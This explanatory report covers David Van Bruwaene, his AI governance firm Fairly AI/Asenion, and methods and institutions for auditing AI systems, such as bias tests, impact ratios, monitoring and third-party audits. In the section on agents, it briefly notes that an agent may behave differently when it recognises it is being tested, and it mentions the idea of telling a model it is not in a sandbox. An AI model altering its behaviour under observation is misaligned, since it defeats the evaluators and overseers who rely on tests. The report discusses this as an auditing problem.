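# David Van Bruwaene on AI auditing and third-party assurance

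## Who David Van Bruwaene is and what he has published on AI audits

David Van Bruwaene is a Canadian entrepreneur with a background in philosophy and cognitive science. He is co-founder and chief executive of Asenion, which sells software for testing and documenting AI systems and traded as Fairly AI until 2025. He works in AI auditing. Lenders, landlords and employers use software to score applicants, and applicants with low scores usually can't tell whether the software made a mistake or marked them down for their sex or race. An auditor tries to find out on their behalf.

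Van Bruwaene has written little about AI audits. Nearly everything under his name consists of two signed articles, a joint interview with his co-founder, and three short statements in announcements. Most of this is promotional, because he runs a company that sells AI governance software and stands to gain when businesses decide they need it.

### Audit, assurance and certification

People use these three words loosely, but the differences between them matter. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan.

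The bank's own staff test the model first. They run several years of old applications through it, compare its predictions with what the borrowers went on to do, and check whether it approves different groups, such as men and women, at different rates. Banks call this model risk management, which means checking and monitoring models whose errors could cause losses. An AI audit is any examination of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria, ending in recorded findings. It doesn't have to be done by an outsider, so the staff's tests count as an audit if they meet those conditions.

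Next the bank hires an outside firm to examine the same model. If the firm neither built nor uses the model and has no stake in the result, it is a third party. Neither arrangement is free of trouble. As Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, an outside auditor may not get access to critical data, while a company that audits itself may have a conflict of interest. (Their own definition of a third party is looser: anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would let in the bank's internal audit department.)

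The outside firm's findings matter to people who took no part in the audit, such as a regulator or a rejected applicant. Assurance is the evidence and reasoned judgement that let someone outside the project rely on claims about the system. An audit report can supply a large part of it, but the regulator will also want to know who approved the model's release and whether the bank has retrained it since the audit. Kim and colleagues take the distinction between audit and assurance from accounting, where an audit verifies a business's statements and records, and assurance also covers the processes that produced them. For AI, they use "audit" to mean an examination of outcomes, mostly after release and mostly to find fault. Assurance also covers the process, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to fix problems. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. The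 broader usage suits Van Bruwaene's case better because his company sells its software for use from early in development onwards.

Last, a certifying body attests to the bank's procedures. Certification is a formal statement that a system or an organisation meets a named standard. For an organisation, the standard might be ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how a company should manage its AI. The certificate shows an outsider that the bank has, for instance, made somebody responsible for each model and requires tests before release. It doesn't show that this particular loan model is fair, because a bank could hold the certificate in good faith and still run a model whose faults its procedures missed. Some bodies also certify individual systems. Purdue University's *Responsible AI Institute* describes a non-profit of that name that offers both assessments and certifications for AI systems, and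 which Fairly AI later joined as a member.

Van Bruwaene's own product is a governance platform, software that an organisation uses to record its AI systems, apply policies to them, run tests and store the evidence. The bank's staff could run their tests in it, and the outside firm could then read the audit trail, a dated record of tests, decisions and approvals. Buying the platform does not count as an audit, but it should make one cheaper.

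### From VISR to Asenion

The short biographies published with Van Bruwaene's trade articles share much of the same text. Dataversity's *David Van Bruwaene* calls him a serial entrepreneur, philosopher and educator, with an academic background in cognitive science and philosophy at Cornell University and "academic relationships" at Berkeley, Ottawa and Waterloo. Digital Insurance's *David Van Bruwaene* adds the University of Guelph. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, goes a little further and says he studied ethics and logic at Cornell, Berkeley and Waterloo, but none of the three sources specifies a degree.

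Before Fairly, he was chief executive and lead data scientist of VISR, where, according to Dataversity, he developed software to detect cyberbullying. SafeToNet, a child-safety company, bought VISR in 2018 for an undisclosed price. Fion Lee-Madan, his co-founder at Fairly, told BetaKit that Van Bruwaene came from a family of computer scientists and was the only person at a start-up he joined who understood both the technology and the ethics. Although this is praise from a business partner, his career supports the claim that he understands both.

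Fairly AI grew out of a research project that began in 2015 and drew on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science. The founders incorporated the company in April 2020. It initially pitched to banks, and Dataversity describes its tools for reporting, bias detection and risk assessment for financial institutions. In an article from around spring 2023, BetaKit reported that the company had raised 1.7 million US dollars in a round led by Flying Fish Partners, a fund that specialises in AI. The article also listed a pre-seed round of 1.1 million in June 2021 and an extension of 600,000 in November 2022. Those two add up to 1.7 million, so the reported figure may be their total rather than new funding. Lee-Madan said at the time that the company had made no significant effort at sales or marketing.

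The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database records a contribution of 300,000 dollars to Fairly AI, from January 2025 to June 2027, to commercialise a tool that looks for security vulnerabilities in AI systems. By then the company had moved beyond checking loan models for bias.

Fairly AI then bought anch.AI, a Swedish company with its own method for assessing the legal and ethical risks of AI. The combined business became Asenion, a reference to Isaac Asimov and his three laws of robotics. The venture capital firm Benhamou Global Ventures (BGV) posted an undated copy of the announcement, *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*. BGV lists it as newer than a post dated 29 April 2025 and, in a later listing, as older than one dated 25 September 2025, so the purchase took place in roughly the middle of 2025. It could have happened slightly before the post, because BGV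 was republishing an announcement from elsewhere. The year looks right because anch.AI dated its framework to 2016 and claimed nine years of work on it.

The Asenion name was in use before the merger. When Fairly joined Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, the non-profit listed "Fairly Asenion" as Fairly's product for small and mid-size businesses. Anna Felländer, who came from anch.AI, became president of the European office and now also has the title of co-founder. A May 2026 press release from the Ethical AI Governance Group (EAIGG, 2026) still gave her that title. Hyperight's *Leading the Human-Centric Shift*, an interview with her, describes Asenion as a platform for "Risk Intelligence and Audit Readiness". "Readiness" is accurate, since a company that uses the platform is preparing for an audit that someone still has to carry out.

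### What he has published

The earliest item is probably the interview with the start-up accelerator Founder Institute. It is undated, but Fairly was still negotiating its pre-seed round, which puts it before the middle of 2021. Both founders explain, mainly to other entrepreneurs and possible customers, what fair machine learning is and how a model trained on discriminatory records tends to repeat the discrimination. The written page does not attribute its quotations to either founder by name. One of them says that a company needs to bring people, process and technology into a single view to produce an audit trail for its lawyers and risk managers. Van Bruwaene presumably agrees with this, but the words may be Lee-Madan's.

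His longest and most detailed signed text is *Bias in AI*, in KMWorld, a trade magazine about knowledge management. He must have written it after 21 April 2021, because he refers to the draft AI rules that the European Commission published that day. He tells business managers with no technical training that bias comes from incomplete data and from the prejudices of the people who design models, and that it can lead to lawsuits and damage a company's reputation as well as harm the people it affects. He recommends remedies including checks before release, documentation and continuous monitoring. He also urges businesses to support regulation, citing an unnamed survey in which 81% of technology leaders who use AI thought that government rules would help define and prevent bias. The article is an introduction for busy people, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a research paper.

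Van Bruwaene made two undated statements on joining other organisations. In the Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute Welcomes New Member*, he says that a shared ecosystem for responsible AI will help organisations grow efficiently as regulators ask more of them. In his statement to Partnership on AI, he says that AI will reach its potential only if people develop and deploy it responsibly. He signs that statement as chief executive of Fairly AI, so it must predate the merger.

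The same goes for his other signed piece, *Empowering Canadian Innovation*, a post for the Canadian Chamber of Commerce. In it, Van Bruwaene tells Canadian businesses that good AI governance will help them compete abroad. He offers two small companies as success stories: Gurulink, an employment agency with an AI career adviser, and Suno Wellness, which makes a mental-health companion app. He credits both with a commitment to fairness and transparency, but reports no test of either product and no sales figure. The post then turns to a Fairly product called "AI Trust & Safety Compliance-in-a-Box". It provides very little evidence about audits, but it does show that he wants to reach firms too small to employ a compliance department.

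The latest item is two sentences he contributed to the 2025 Asenion launch statement, aimed at companies worried about the EU's AI Act and its fines of up to 7% of global revenue.

This list is incomplete. Dataversity and Digital Insurance both have author pages for him, which suggests that he wrote for both, but neither page lists an article. Given Digital Insurance's readership, he may well have written something there about insurers and AI risk that appears nowhere else.

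Van Bruwaene does not use the word "audit" in either of the signed articles or any of the three statements that survive. He writes about analysis, documentation, monitoring and compliance checks. But the Responsible AI Institute calls Fairly an "on-demand AI Audit platform", and the Founder Institute calls it a tool for organisations to audit their AI systems. Any account of his views on audits is therefore partly a reconstruction from what he says about their components.

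### His general position

In the launch statement that BGV republished, Van Bruwaene warns of a "fatal misalignment" between what engineers tune AI to do and what people care about once it enters their lives. He doesn't elaborate, but the loan model offers a possible example. An engineer trains the model to predict repayment as accurately as possible and judges it by that accuracy. The applicant may care more about whether the bank turned her down for a reason she could understand and contest, and more accurate predictions won't give her such a reason.

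He comes closest to arguing for this in a passage on credit scores in KMWorld. Although a credit score looks like an objective record of spending and payment, he argues that careful people may score lower because their parents had less money to help them, so automated decisions reflect an old gap in wealth between groups. If he is right, better engineering alone won't help, because a model can work exactly as its makers intended and still pass on the inequality. His other example in the same article is a different problem, which more data would fix. In it, a model generalizes from two tall people with poor credit to all tall people. The 2025 slogan seems to depend on the kind of failure in the credit-score example, which he has not developed further in print. Nor does he discuss misalignment in the sense common among AI safety researchers, where a system pursues goals that its developers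 did not intend.

Van Bruwaene also argues that governance helps get AI adopted. He told Partnership on AI that he wants to safeguard the use of AI "without minimizing innovation", and in the Chamber of Commerce post he promises that good governance will bring products to market faster. He gives no figures for this effect, but his co-founder, Lee-Madan, claims in the launch statement that companies can get up to 45% more AI models into production with Asenion. A footnote credits that figure to a Gartner study of governance for generative AI, so it does not appear to be a measurement of Asenion's customers.

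Checks could speed things up, since a bank's lawyers may well approve a loan model sooner if they have a clear record of how it behaved in tests. Still, the two halves of the position are in tension. If the misalignment is fatal, some systems ought to stay off the market, and an examination that never delays anything is probably not finding much. Van Bruwaene allows for this when he asks developers to look for bias before release, but he gives no example of a product that an examination held back. He comes closest to saying who should decide in KMWorld, where he remarks that good documentation lets business owners make educated decisions about a model, which leaves the decision with the business that wants to use it.

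## What an examination of an AI system should check

Van Bruwaene gives his fullest account of what to check in KMWorld, though he mostly doesn't explain how to run the checks. A bank applying them to its loan model would start with the training data.

### The data and the people who chose it

The first cause of bias Van Bruwaene lists is incomplete data. His example is a model that rates all tall people as poor credit risks because two tall people in its data had poor credit. A real credit model would rarely learn so crude a rule from two records, but a similar problem occurs when a bank has lent to very few people from some group and the model has to extrapolate from them to the rest of the group.

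In Douglas Blakey's *AI fairness in banking*, an undated interview for a banking trade magazine, Van Bruwaene describes "a simple test" for this. The bank checks whether its data include enough people from each legally protected category, such as race, age or religion, for the model to be accurate about all of them. He doesn't suggest how many are enough, which is harder to decide than counting them. An examiner would probably measure the model's errors separately for each group and see whether they keep falling as more records are added.

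The second cause is the prejudice of the people who design the model. An examiner can't measure that directly, but can look at the choices it may have influenced, especially the choice of inputs. Van Bruwaene told Blakey that banks need to find out whether any input, such as zip code, correlates with a protected category and could bias the result against it. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing bias in algorithmic decisions cannot rely on blind approaches* adds less obvious examples, such as the type of phone a person owns and the apps on it, which can stand in for gender or age. So removing race from the inputs isn't enough to make a bank's model fair.

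Van Bruwaene recommends a diverse team to counter prejudice, because people from different backgrounds bring different experience to the choice of variables. That's plausible, though he offers no evidence of how much it helps. A list of who built the model would also be weak evidence of how it treats applicants, so his advice is more useful for hiring a team than for auditing a model.

### Retraining copies of the model

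Van Bruwaene wants someone to analyse the model's results for bias before release. He writes that the typical method is to train several copies of the same model on different data sets to isolate a variable.

Suppose the examiner suspects postcode. She trains one copy on the bank's full records and another on the same records without the postcode. Everything else stays the same, including the algorithm and the score an applicant needs for approval. Both copies then judge the same set of applicants, none of whom appeared in the training data. If the results for some group change, postcode is the likely reason. (Training usually involves some randomness, so a careful examiner would train several copies of each kind.)

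In an invented example with 600 applicants, the impact ratio is group B's approval rate divided by group A's, because A is the more favoured group.

| Invented loan model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With postcode | 240 of 400 (60%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Without postcode | 232 of 400 (58%) | 98 of 200 (49%) | 0.84 |

Removing the postcode cuts the gap from 18 percentage points to 9. The bank also approves 330 people in total instead of 324, although it would still need to check that defaults don't rise.

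The test has a weakness that Van Bruwaene doesn't mention. If two inputs carry much the same information, such as postcode and the branch where the customer banks, removing either one may change very little, because the model can use the other. An examiner who removed them one at a time could wrongly clear both.

### What the impact ratio leaves out

The second copy passes the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring. Under federal guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the top group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The guidelines date from 1978, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, plans to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that the final action was projected for November 2026 and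 would take effect in January 2027. It added that, according to the EEOC, other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software uses the same ratio.

The guidelines cover hiring, so a lender who applies the rule is borrowing a hiring convention. Van Bruwaene does not mention the rule or the ratio in KMWorld or the Blakey interview.

The model in the example only just passes, since six fewer approvals in group B would have brought the ratio below 0.80. If the 600 applicants are a random sample of the people who apply, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.5 to 17.5 points for the gap and about 0.72 to just under 1 for the ratio. The same figures could therefore come from a model that treats the groups almost equally or from one that clearly fails the rule.

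The ratio also does not measure errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 230 of the applicants in group A and 120 of those in group B would repay a loan. The second copy might approve 207 of these reliable borrowers in group A and 84 in group B. It would then reject 10% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 30% of those in group B, but the impact ratio would still be 0.84.

A real bank can't complete this calculation because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The Center for Financial Inclusion describes a simpler test that needs only the default rate, each borrower's score at approval and the group of interest. If borrowers in group B default less often than borrowers in group A with the same score, the model probably scores group B too harshly.

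The ratio also doesn't show what causes the gap. The remaining 9 points could reflect a real difference in income, another input that stands in for group membership, or old records from loan officers who treated group B badly. The bank should respond differently to each.

CDEI (2021), a British government advisory body on data ethics, points out that there are several incompatible concepts of fairness, so a better formula will not settle which one to use. If a bank equalises approval rates between groups, its error rates may move further apart. Van Bruwaene seems to accept this. The posted takeaways from *AI Fariness and Adversarial Debiasing*, a talk he gave in August 2020 (the misspelling is in the title), include the point that people still have to debate which definition to use. In the abstract he calls for a "difficult conversation" between data scientists and the senior managers who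 sign off products without understanding the models inside them. An audit should therefore record which definition the bank chose and who chose it, since a different choice could have turned a pass into a fail.

### Testing for bias without the sensitive data

All of these calculations require the examiner to know who belongs to group B, which the bank often doesn't know. Many countries restrict the collection of such data. Applicants may also be unwilling to tell a model's developers their race or religion, as *Blind Justice*, a paper on testing for fairness with encrypted data, points out. But Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Fairness versus privacy* notes that a system's outcomes can be biased even when it uses no sensitive information, and that most methods of detecting the bias need that information.

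Fairly AI's answer is a "sensitive feature escrow service". In the Responsible AI Institute announcement, the company describes it in one line, as "on-demand bias testing without direct access to sensitive data". The steps below show how such a service would generally work, though Fairly's may differ.

1. An intermediary collects each applicant's race and sex, along with an application number.
2. The developer trains the model without that information, then sends the intermediary a list of application numbers and decisions.
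3. The intermediary matches the two lists and works out the approval rate for each group.
4. The developer receives the rates and the impact ratio, but nothing about any individual.

The developer may still be able to work out what the intermediary is withholding. Suppose he submits the second model's decisions twice, changing one woman's refusal to an approval the second time. He can then tell her group from the impact ratio, which will rise from 0.845 to 0.853 if she belongs to group B and fall to 0.841 if she belongs to group A. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, study this danger where a company's compliance team holds the protected data and its developers do not. They propose adding random noise to the answers. An intermediary could also limit the number of tests, although that fits badly with offering them on demand. Fairly's one line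 mentions neither safeguard.

Escrow also can't supply data that nobody has. If most applicants decline to state their race, the intermediary will test the model on only the few who state it, and they may not be typical.

### Explanation, stability and documentation

The next two checks come from Fairly AI's product description, and Van Bruwaene has not proposed them in his own name. *Fairly AI*, an entry in the OECD's unvetted catalogue of AI tools, lists problems that audit teams face with AI models. These include the difficulty of explaining how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, and instability when conditions change.

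An examiner can check how inputs affect outputs by taking an application that the model rejected and changing one input at a time until the model approves it. If two more years at the same address would have been enough, the bank can tell the applicant and consider whether time at an address should matter that much. The examiner has to keep the altered applications realistic, because little can be learned from an impossible one, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job.

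To test stability, she can run the model on applicants from another year or region, or cut everyone's income by 10% to imitate a recession, and see how much approvals and errors change for each group. The impact ratio might fall from 0.84 in a good year to 0.70 in a bad one. The catalogue entry doesn't say how much change is acceptable. Fairly seems to leave this to the customer, since the Responsible AI Institute announcement describes more than 95 "configurable" controls with numerical conditions for acceptance. This is reasonable for software that serves many industries, but a customer could set very low pass marks, so an outside examiner should check the marks as well as the results.

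In KMWorld, Van Bruwaene recommends documentation that lets people with different specialisms and levels of skill review a model's logic. An examiner could test this by giving the documentation to a loan officer who had no part in building the model and asking her to explain a particular refusal. Van Bruwaene goes too far when he suggests that business owners will then know "exactly what a model does and how". Documentation can only record what the developers intended and what they found when they tested the model, which may still give a strange result for an applicant unlike anyone in the tests.

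### After release

Van Bruwaene wants companies to monitor every model continuously for as long as they use it, and to check regularly that it stays within their risk guidelines. He also suggests asking customers about their experience with the AI. For a lender, this leaves out the people most worth asking, because those the model refused never became customers.

He doesn't say how often to check or what should count as a warning, and a bank can easily get this wrong. Suppose 100 people from group A and 50 from group B apply each month, and the model's underlying approval rates stay at 58% and 49%. The monthly impact ratio will fall below 0.80 by chance more than a third of the time. If staff investigate every dip, they will soon stop taking the alarms seriously, but waiting for a full year of data could leave a real fault in place for that year. The bank has to decide in advance how large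 a drop, over how many applicants, will trigger an investigation.

### Generative models and agents

The KMWorld article describes models that sort people or things into categories. Many companies now buy access to another firm's large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and build on that. They can rarely run the retraining test because they have neither the training data nor the money to train even one copy.

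It can vary the inputs instead. If it sends the model several hundred loan applications, each once under a typically male name and once under a typically female one, it can find out whether the name affects the answer. It won't find out which part of the training data is responsible, so its only remedy may be to complain to the supplier or switch to another. The impact ratio is also harder to use, because somebody must first classify each paragraph of advice as favourable or unfavourable.

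Van Bruwaene's company appears to have moved towards tests of this kind. An audience member's notes on one of his talks, digitalyoshixi's *Asenion Security for AI*, describe "probes" that each target a particular weakness and have criteria for judging the response. They also mention benchmarks that count the racial groups in generated images, and an AI that checks whether other AI agents comply with the rules. The notes may not reflect his views precisely. The launch statement that BGV republished also advertises "testing Agents" for generative and agentic systems, but gives no test results.

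A single examination also goes out of date, because the supplier may update the model at any time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, warns that a static report can become stale within days or weeks. It recommends checking each claim as often as its subject changes, with automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change.

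*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a more modest scheme for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as search and databases. The company lists everything the agent depends on, including its model, prompts, files and permissions. It then writes down the minimum conditions the agent must meet to count as ready for use, and tests them on a schedule and after any relevant change. These tests are meant to catch breakdowns early, so an agent could pass them all and still treat group B unfairly. A lender would have to add its bias tests to the conditions.

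In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) reviewed thirteen frameworks for AI audit and assurance and found that these rely on documents and lack the automation and continuous monitoring that agents need. They propose converting evidence from many tools into pass-or-fail results and combining these into a continuously updated verdict on the whole organisation. Their method reached the "posture-ready" level on a benchmark that they designed themselves, which is weak evidence that it would catch more faults. Pass-or-fail results also lose information. The loan model's 0.84 would be recorded as a pass, without the interval that extends down to 0.72.

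Van Bruwaene was calling for continuous monitoring well before these papers appeared. They support his general point and add details his article lacks, such as which changes should trigger a new test and when an old result should expire. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also says that one-time certification is not enough for agents, but it describes the techniques for auditing them continuously at scale as being in their infancy.

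An agent may do something unacceptable on the way to a final answer that looks fine, so an examiner has to follow the whole sequence of actions and the reasons for them. An agent can also behave differently when it works with other agents or recognises that someone is testing it. According to digitalyoshixi, a suggestion in the talk for the last problem was to tell the model that it is not in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), though that would help only if the model believed it.

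An examination that uses one AI to judge another also needs a way to check the judge. The notes on the talk mention test sets written by people, which could show how often the judge gets known cases right but can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of yet. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* leaves open whether humans, simpler AI systems or other agents that have passed certification should do the checking.

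## Who should do the audit, and who can rely on it

Van Bruwaene doesn't say outright, in anything he has signed, who should examine a bank's loan model. Judging by what his company sells, he seems to think the bank should mostly do it itself, using good software, with regulators making sure it does.

### Self-examination, with regulators behind it

Fairly AI's platform tests both the models a firm built and the ones it bought, according to the Responsible AI Institute. This matters most to a small lender, which may not know how the credit score it relies on is calculated. Data scientists, lawyers and internal auditors share the same records, which the platform turns into reports for different readers, using templates the firm can change. Blakey places the product across a bank's "three lines of defence", meaning three groups of bank employees: the teams that run the models, the risk staff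 who check those teams, and the internal auditors who check both.

Van Bruwaene looks to regulation to supply the pressure, though he told Blakey that he had mixed feelings about it. Banks were already hiring specialists to look for bias, but "there is always the profit motive", and he didn't expect the work to get the same priority without a push from regulators. In KMWorld, he calls for regulation without expressing such doubts and names American, Canadian and British financial regulators that were then asking for views on AI. He doesn't say what the rules should require.

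His point about profit could also apply to the audit itself. A bank that would neglect fairness to save money might also be slow to record a bad result, and its own employees do the recording. That is the usual argument for an outside auditor. Van Bruwaene neither calls for one nor argues against one in his signed articles, his statements or the interview with Blakey.

His company, Fairly, has nevertheless worked alongside an audit firm, Sensiba. *How ISO/IEC 42001 Is Changing the Game for AI-First Companies* is Sensiba's account of its work for Nebuly, which makes analytics software for chatbots. Nebuly's customers had started asking about the EU's AI Act, and in late 2024 the company decided to seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Fairly prepared Nebuly for the audit and helped it act on the findings, but left the audit and the verdict to Sensiba. The account is an advertisement and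 leaves out what Sensiba found.

### The case for an outsider

*Independent evaluations*, part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, warns that organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves. It also warns that pressure to open up to outsiders can make self-examination less rigorous, which is a reason to keep some testing private. A bank's data scientist, for example, will probably write fewer notes if she expects a rejected applicant's lawyer to read them. The bank therefore has good reason to test frankly in private and then bring in an outside evaluator.

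The same question arises for the companies that build the most powerful AI. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) to promote independent audits of these companies. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he says that nobody forces them to work with outside experts and that they are working out the norms on their own. Van Bruwaene made much the same complaint about banks, but Brundage concluded that outsiders should do the checking.

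### Who pays, and who sets the criteria

New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since 2023, so its experience is more useful here than most proposals. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use an automated hiring tool in the city without a bias audit and notices to candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent third party must repeat the audit every year, according to *NYC Bias Audit*, a page from BABL AI, which sells these audits. Holistic AI's *Navigating New York City's Local Law 144* adds that the auditor may not have an employment relationship with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor.

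The employer still has to hire the auditor. This can affect the result even without corruption, because an auditor known for strictness may get less work. Nebuly's co-founder says he chose Sensiba because he already had a good relationship with the firm from earlier audits and its process suited a start-up that needs to move fast. He also wanted a reputable auditor, because Nebuly sells to big companies. That last reason helps, since an auditor who passes everyone will eventually lose the reputation its clients pay for, but that could take a long time. A regulator could remove the problem by assigning auditors itself and charging employers a fee.

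The employer also decides whether it needs an audit. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer who tells recruiters to give the score and the interview equal weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and no auditor will check whether the recruiters do so.

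Someone also has to decide what counts as passing. The city's rules tell auditors how to calculate impact ratios but set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, although people who sue for discrimination may use the ratio as evidence. *Independent Audit of AI systems*, from the non-profit ForHumanity, proposes a much stricter system, with yes-or-no criteria that governments have approved or the market has adopted, independent certifying bodies to apply them, and regular audits that no company can decline. ForHumanity calls this an "infrastructure of trust" and models it on fifty years of financial auditing. Van Bruwaene doesn't use that phrase in his texts or propose anything as demanding.

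Yes-or-no criteria leave an auditor little room to favour a client. They also discard information, as the loan model's bare pass at 0.84 did, and their quality depends on whoever keeps them up to date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, think current efforts go wrong in this upkeep. They consider internal auditing insufficient and argue that present approaches can be actively harmful, partly because competing standards multiply and companies can ignore them. They want a permanent board to write audit standards and revise them as the technology changes, as happens in accounting.

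Having a board set the pass marks seems better than letting each customer set its own, as Fairly's configurable controls do. But the large AI companies employ many of the people who understand the technology best, so the board would have to draw on their expertise without letting the companies write the rules for their own products. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue for audits that governments mandate and professional auditors perform. Mandatory audits would at least give the board's standards some force.

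### How much the auditor can see

An outsider who only sends applications to the loan model and reads the answers can measure its approval rates, but she can't retrain it without the postcode or find out whether the bank ran a test with worse results last month and left it out of the file.

Brundage and more than thirty co-authors address this by grading audits in the paper they published when AVERI launched. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited period. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to have deep but secure access to confidential information, because a company can't publish everything an auditor needs to see.

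The levels are meant for a handful of very large developers, and the top one would make no sense for a small lender. But the idea behind them would be useful to anyone who reads an audit report. What "We found no bias" means depends on whether the auditor spent two days sending in test applications or a month with the training data, and most readers have no way to tell which.

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have tried a more conventional process. The assessor first charts who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. She then interviews each of those people from a prepared script, rates the system against a table of good practice, and writes a report modelled on the ones accountants produce. The researchers tested the process on a tool that tags documents at a large private firm and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and they asked experts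 to review it. They report that the process was usable in both places and revealed problems specific to each system.

That is encouraging, and it is more testing than most such frameworks get. But two trials can't show whether an outsider would find more than a firm's own staff. Interviews also depend on people being willing to talk, and an organisation that volunteers for a university's trial is probably more open than one that is required to find an auditor.

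### Selling both the software and the verdict

If Asenion also issued verdicts on its customers' models, it would have two reasons to be lenient. A customer whose model failed might cancel its subscription, and reporting a fault that Asenion's own software had missed would embarrass the company.

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, 25 million dollars for the audit and 27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the United States banned auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit. Similarly, ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids them to act as consultants on those systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify under ISO/IEC 42001. The arrangement at Nebuly, with one firm preparing and another judging, fits these rules.

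The line is less clear at BABL AI, which offers employers a free package to help them comply with Local Law 144 on the same page where it describes the audits. A free guide is much less of a problem than building the client's system or charging the client to fix what the auditor will later inspect, and a firm that explains its criteria in advance helps everyone.

Asenion's problem is more that people may mistake the software's output for a verdict. The customer picked the tests, set the pass marks and edited the template, but the compliance report can look very official because it comes from a specialist's software. An outside auditor should ask for the underlying records and treat the report as the customer's self-assessment.

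### What automated evidence can save

The best reply on Van Bruwaene's behalf is that good records make the outsider's job cheaper. Deloitte's *The role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem* predicts that external assurance teams will stop repeating technical tests that automated systems have already run. They will check instead that the company has set up its controls properly, that the monitoring covers the right risks and that the data coming out of it are complete and reliable. (Deloitte sells assurance, so it is describing work that it hopes to do.)

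Suppose the bank's platform holds records of 400 tests, and 20 of them are wrong, whether by carelessness or on purpose. An auditor who reruns 60 tests chosen at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the wrong records. She can then decide whether to investigate further after repeating only 15% of the tests. Without dated records of the data and model version used in each test, she couldn't rerun them and would have to start from scratch. Automation should also make audits more consistent, because software runs a test the same way at every bank, provided the banks don't change the settings.

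But her sample can't include tests that the bank never ran, and a platform contains only what people enter into it. CybExer's *AI Assurance Platforms* says that such software records where training data came from "as declared", which doesn't prove that the company obtained the data lawfully or labelled them correctly. If a bank's staff wrongly record that a data set covers all its branches, every later test will repeat the mistake, even if the test is dated correctly.

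So the reply works for cost and mostly for consistency, but an outsider is still needed to choose some tests of her own and go back to a few original loan files.

### What the law requires

Van Bruwaene wanted a regulatory push, and one is slowly coming. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *brAInfood*, a Belgian guide from August 2026, explains how a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act's deadlines. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

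Even then, the Act won't require most banks to have an outside audit. Providers of credit scoring and hiring systems can assess their own systems against the requirements, with documentation that the authorities can ask to see. Asenion's software is for something close to this kind of self-assessment. The 7% fines in the company's launch statement are the maximum for banned practices, while most breaches of the high-risk duties carry a maximum of 3%.

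Illinois has gone further for a much smaller group. Its July 2026 law is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A lender that only uses one of those developers' models would have no new duty, but it might get a better answer when it asks the developer what an auditor found.

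### Customers

In his post for the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, Van Bruwaene argues that consumers and businesses increasingly care about ethics when they choose technology, so companies with strong governance can win market share. His two examples, Gurulink's career adviser and Suno Wellness's companion app, handle sensitive information, so trust plausibly matters to their users. But he doesn't plainly state that either company bought Fairly's software, and he gives no results from them, so the post shows only that he believes good governance brings this advantage. He could support the claim by reporting how often customers ask for governance records before signing, and how many deals companies win with and without those records.

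Someone who confides in a mental-health app can't inspect it, and would learn little from a claim that it meets "the highest standards of fairness and accountability". New York's law is more helpful to the public because it requires employers to publish a summary of the audit results. A job applicant can look up the impact ratio for her group, and a journalist or lawyer can interpret it if she doesn't understand it.

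In the BGV announcement, Lee-Madan quoted a Gartner figure of up to 45% more AI models in production, which measures a different kind of benefit. A company that would otherwise launch 20 models could launch at most 29, and many would presumably gain less. The figure also counts only launches, so it doesn't measure whether the extra models treat the people they affect well.

### Buyers

A company buying AI software often can't test it properly before signing, so it may ask the seller for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard is voluntary, but Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* attributes much of the interest in it to new regulation and pressure from large buyers, citing the AI requirements in Microsoft's programme for its suppliers. Nebuly looked for a standard for the same reason.

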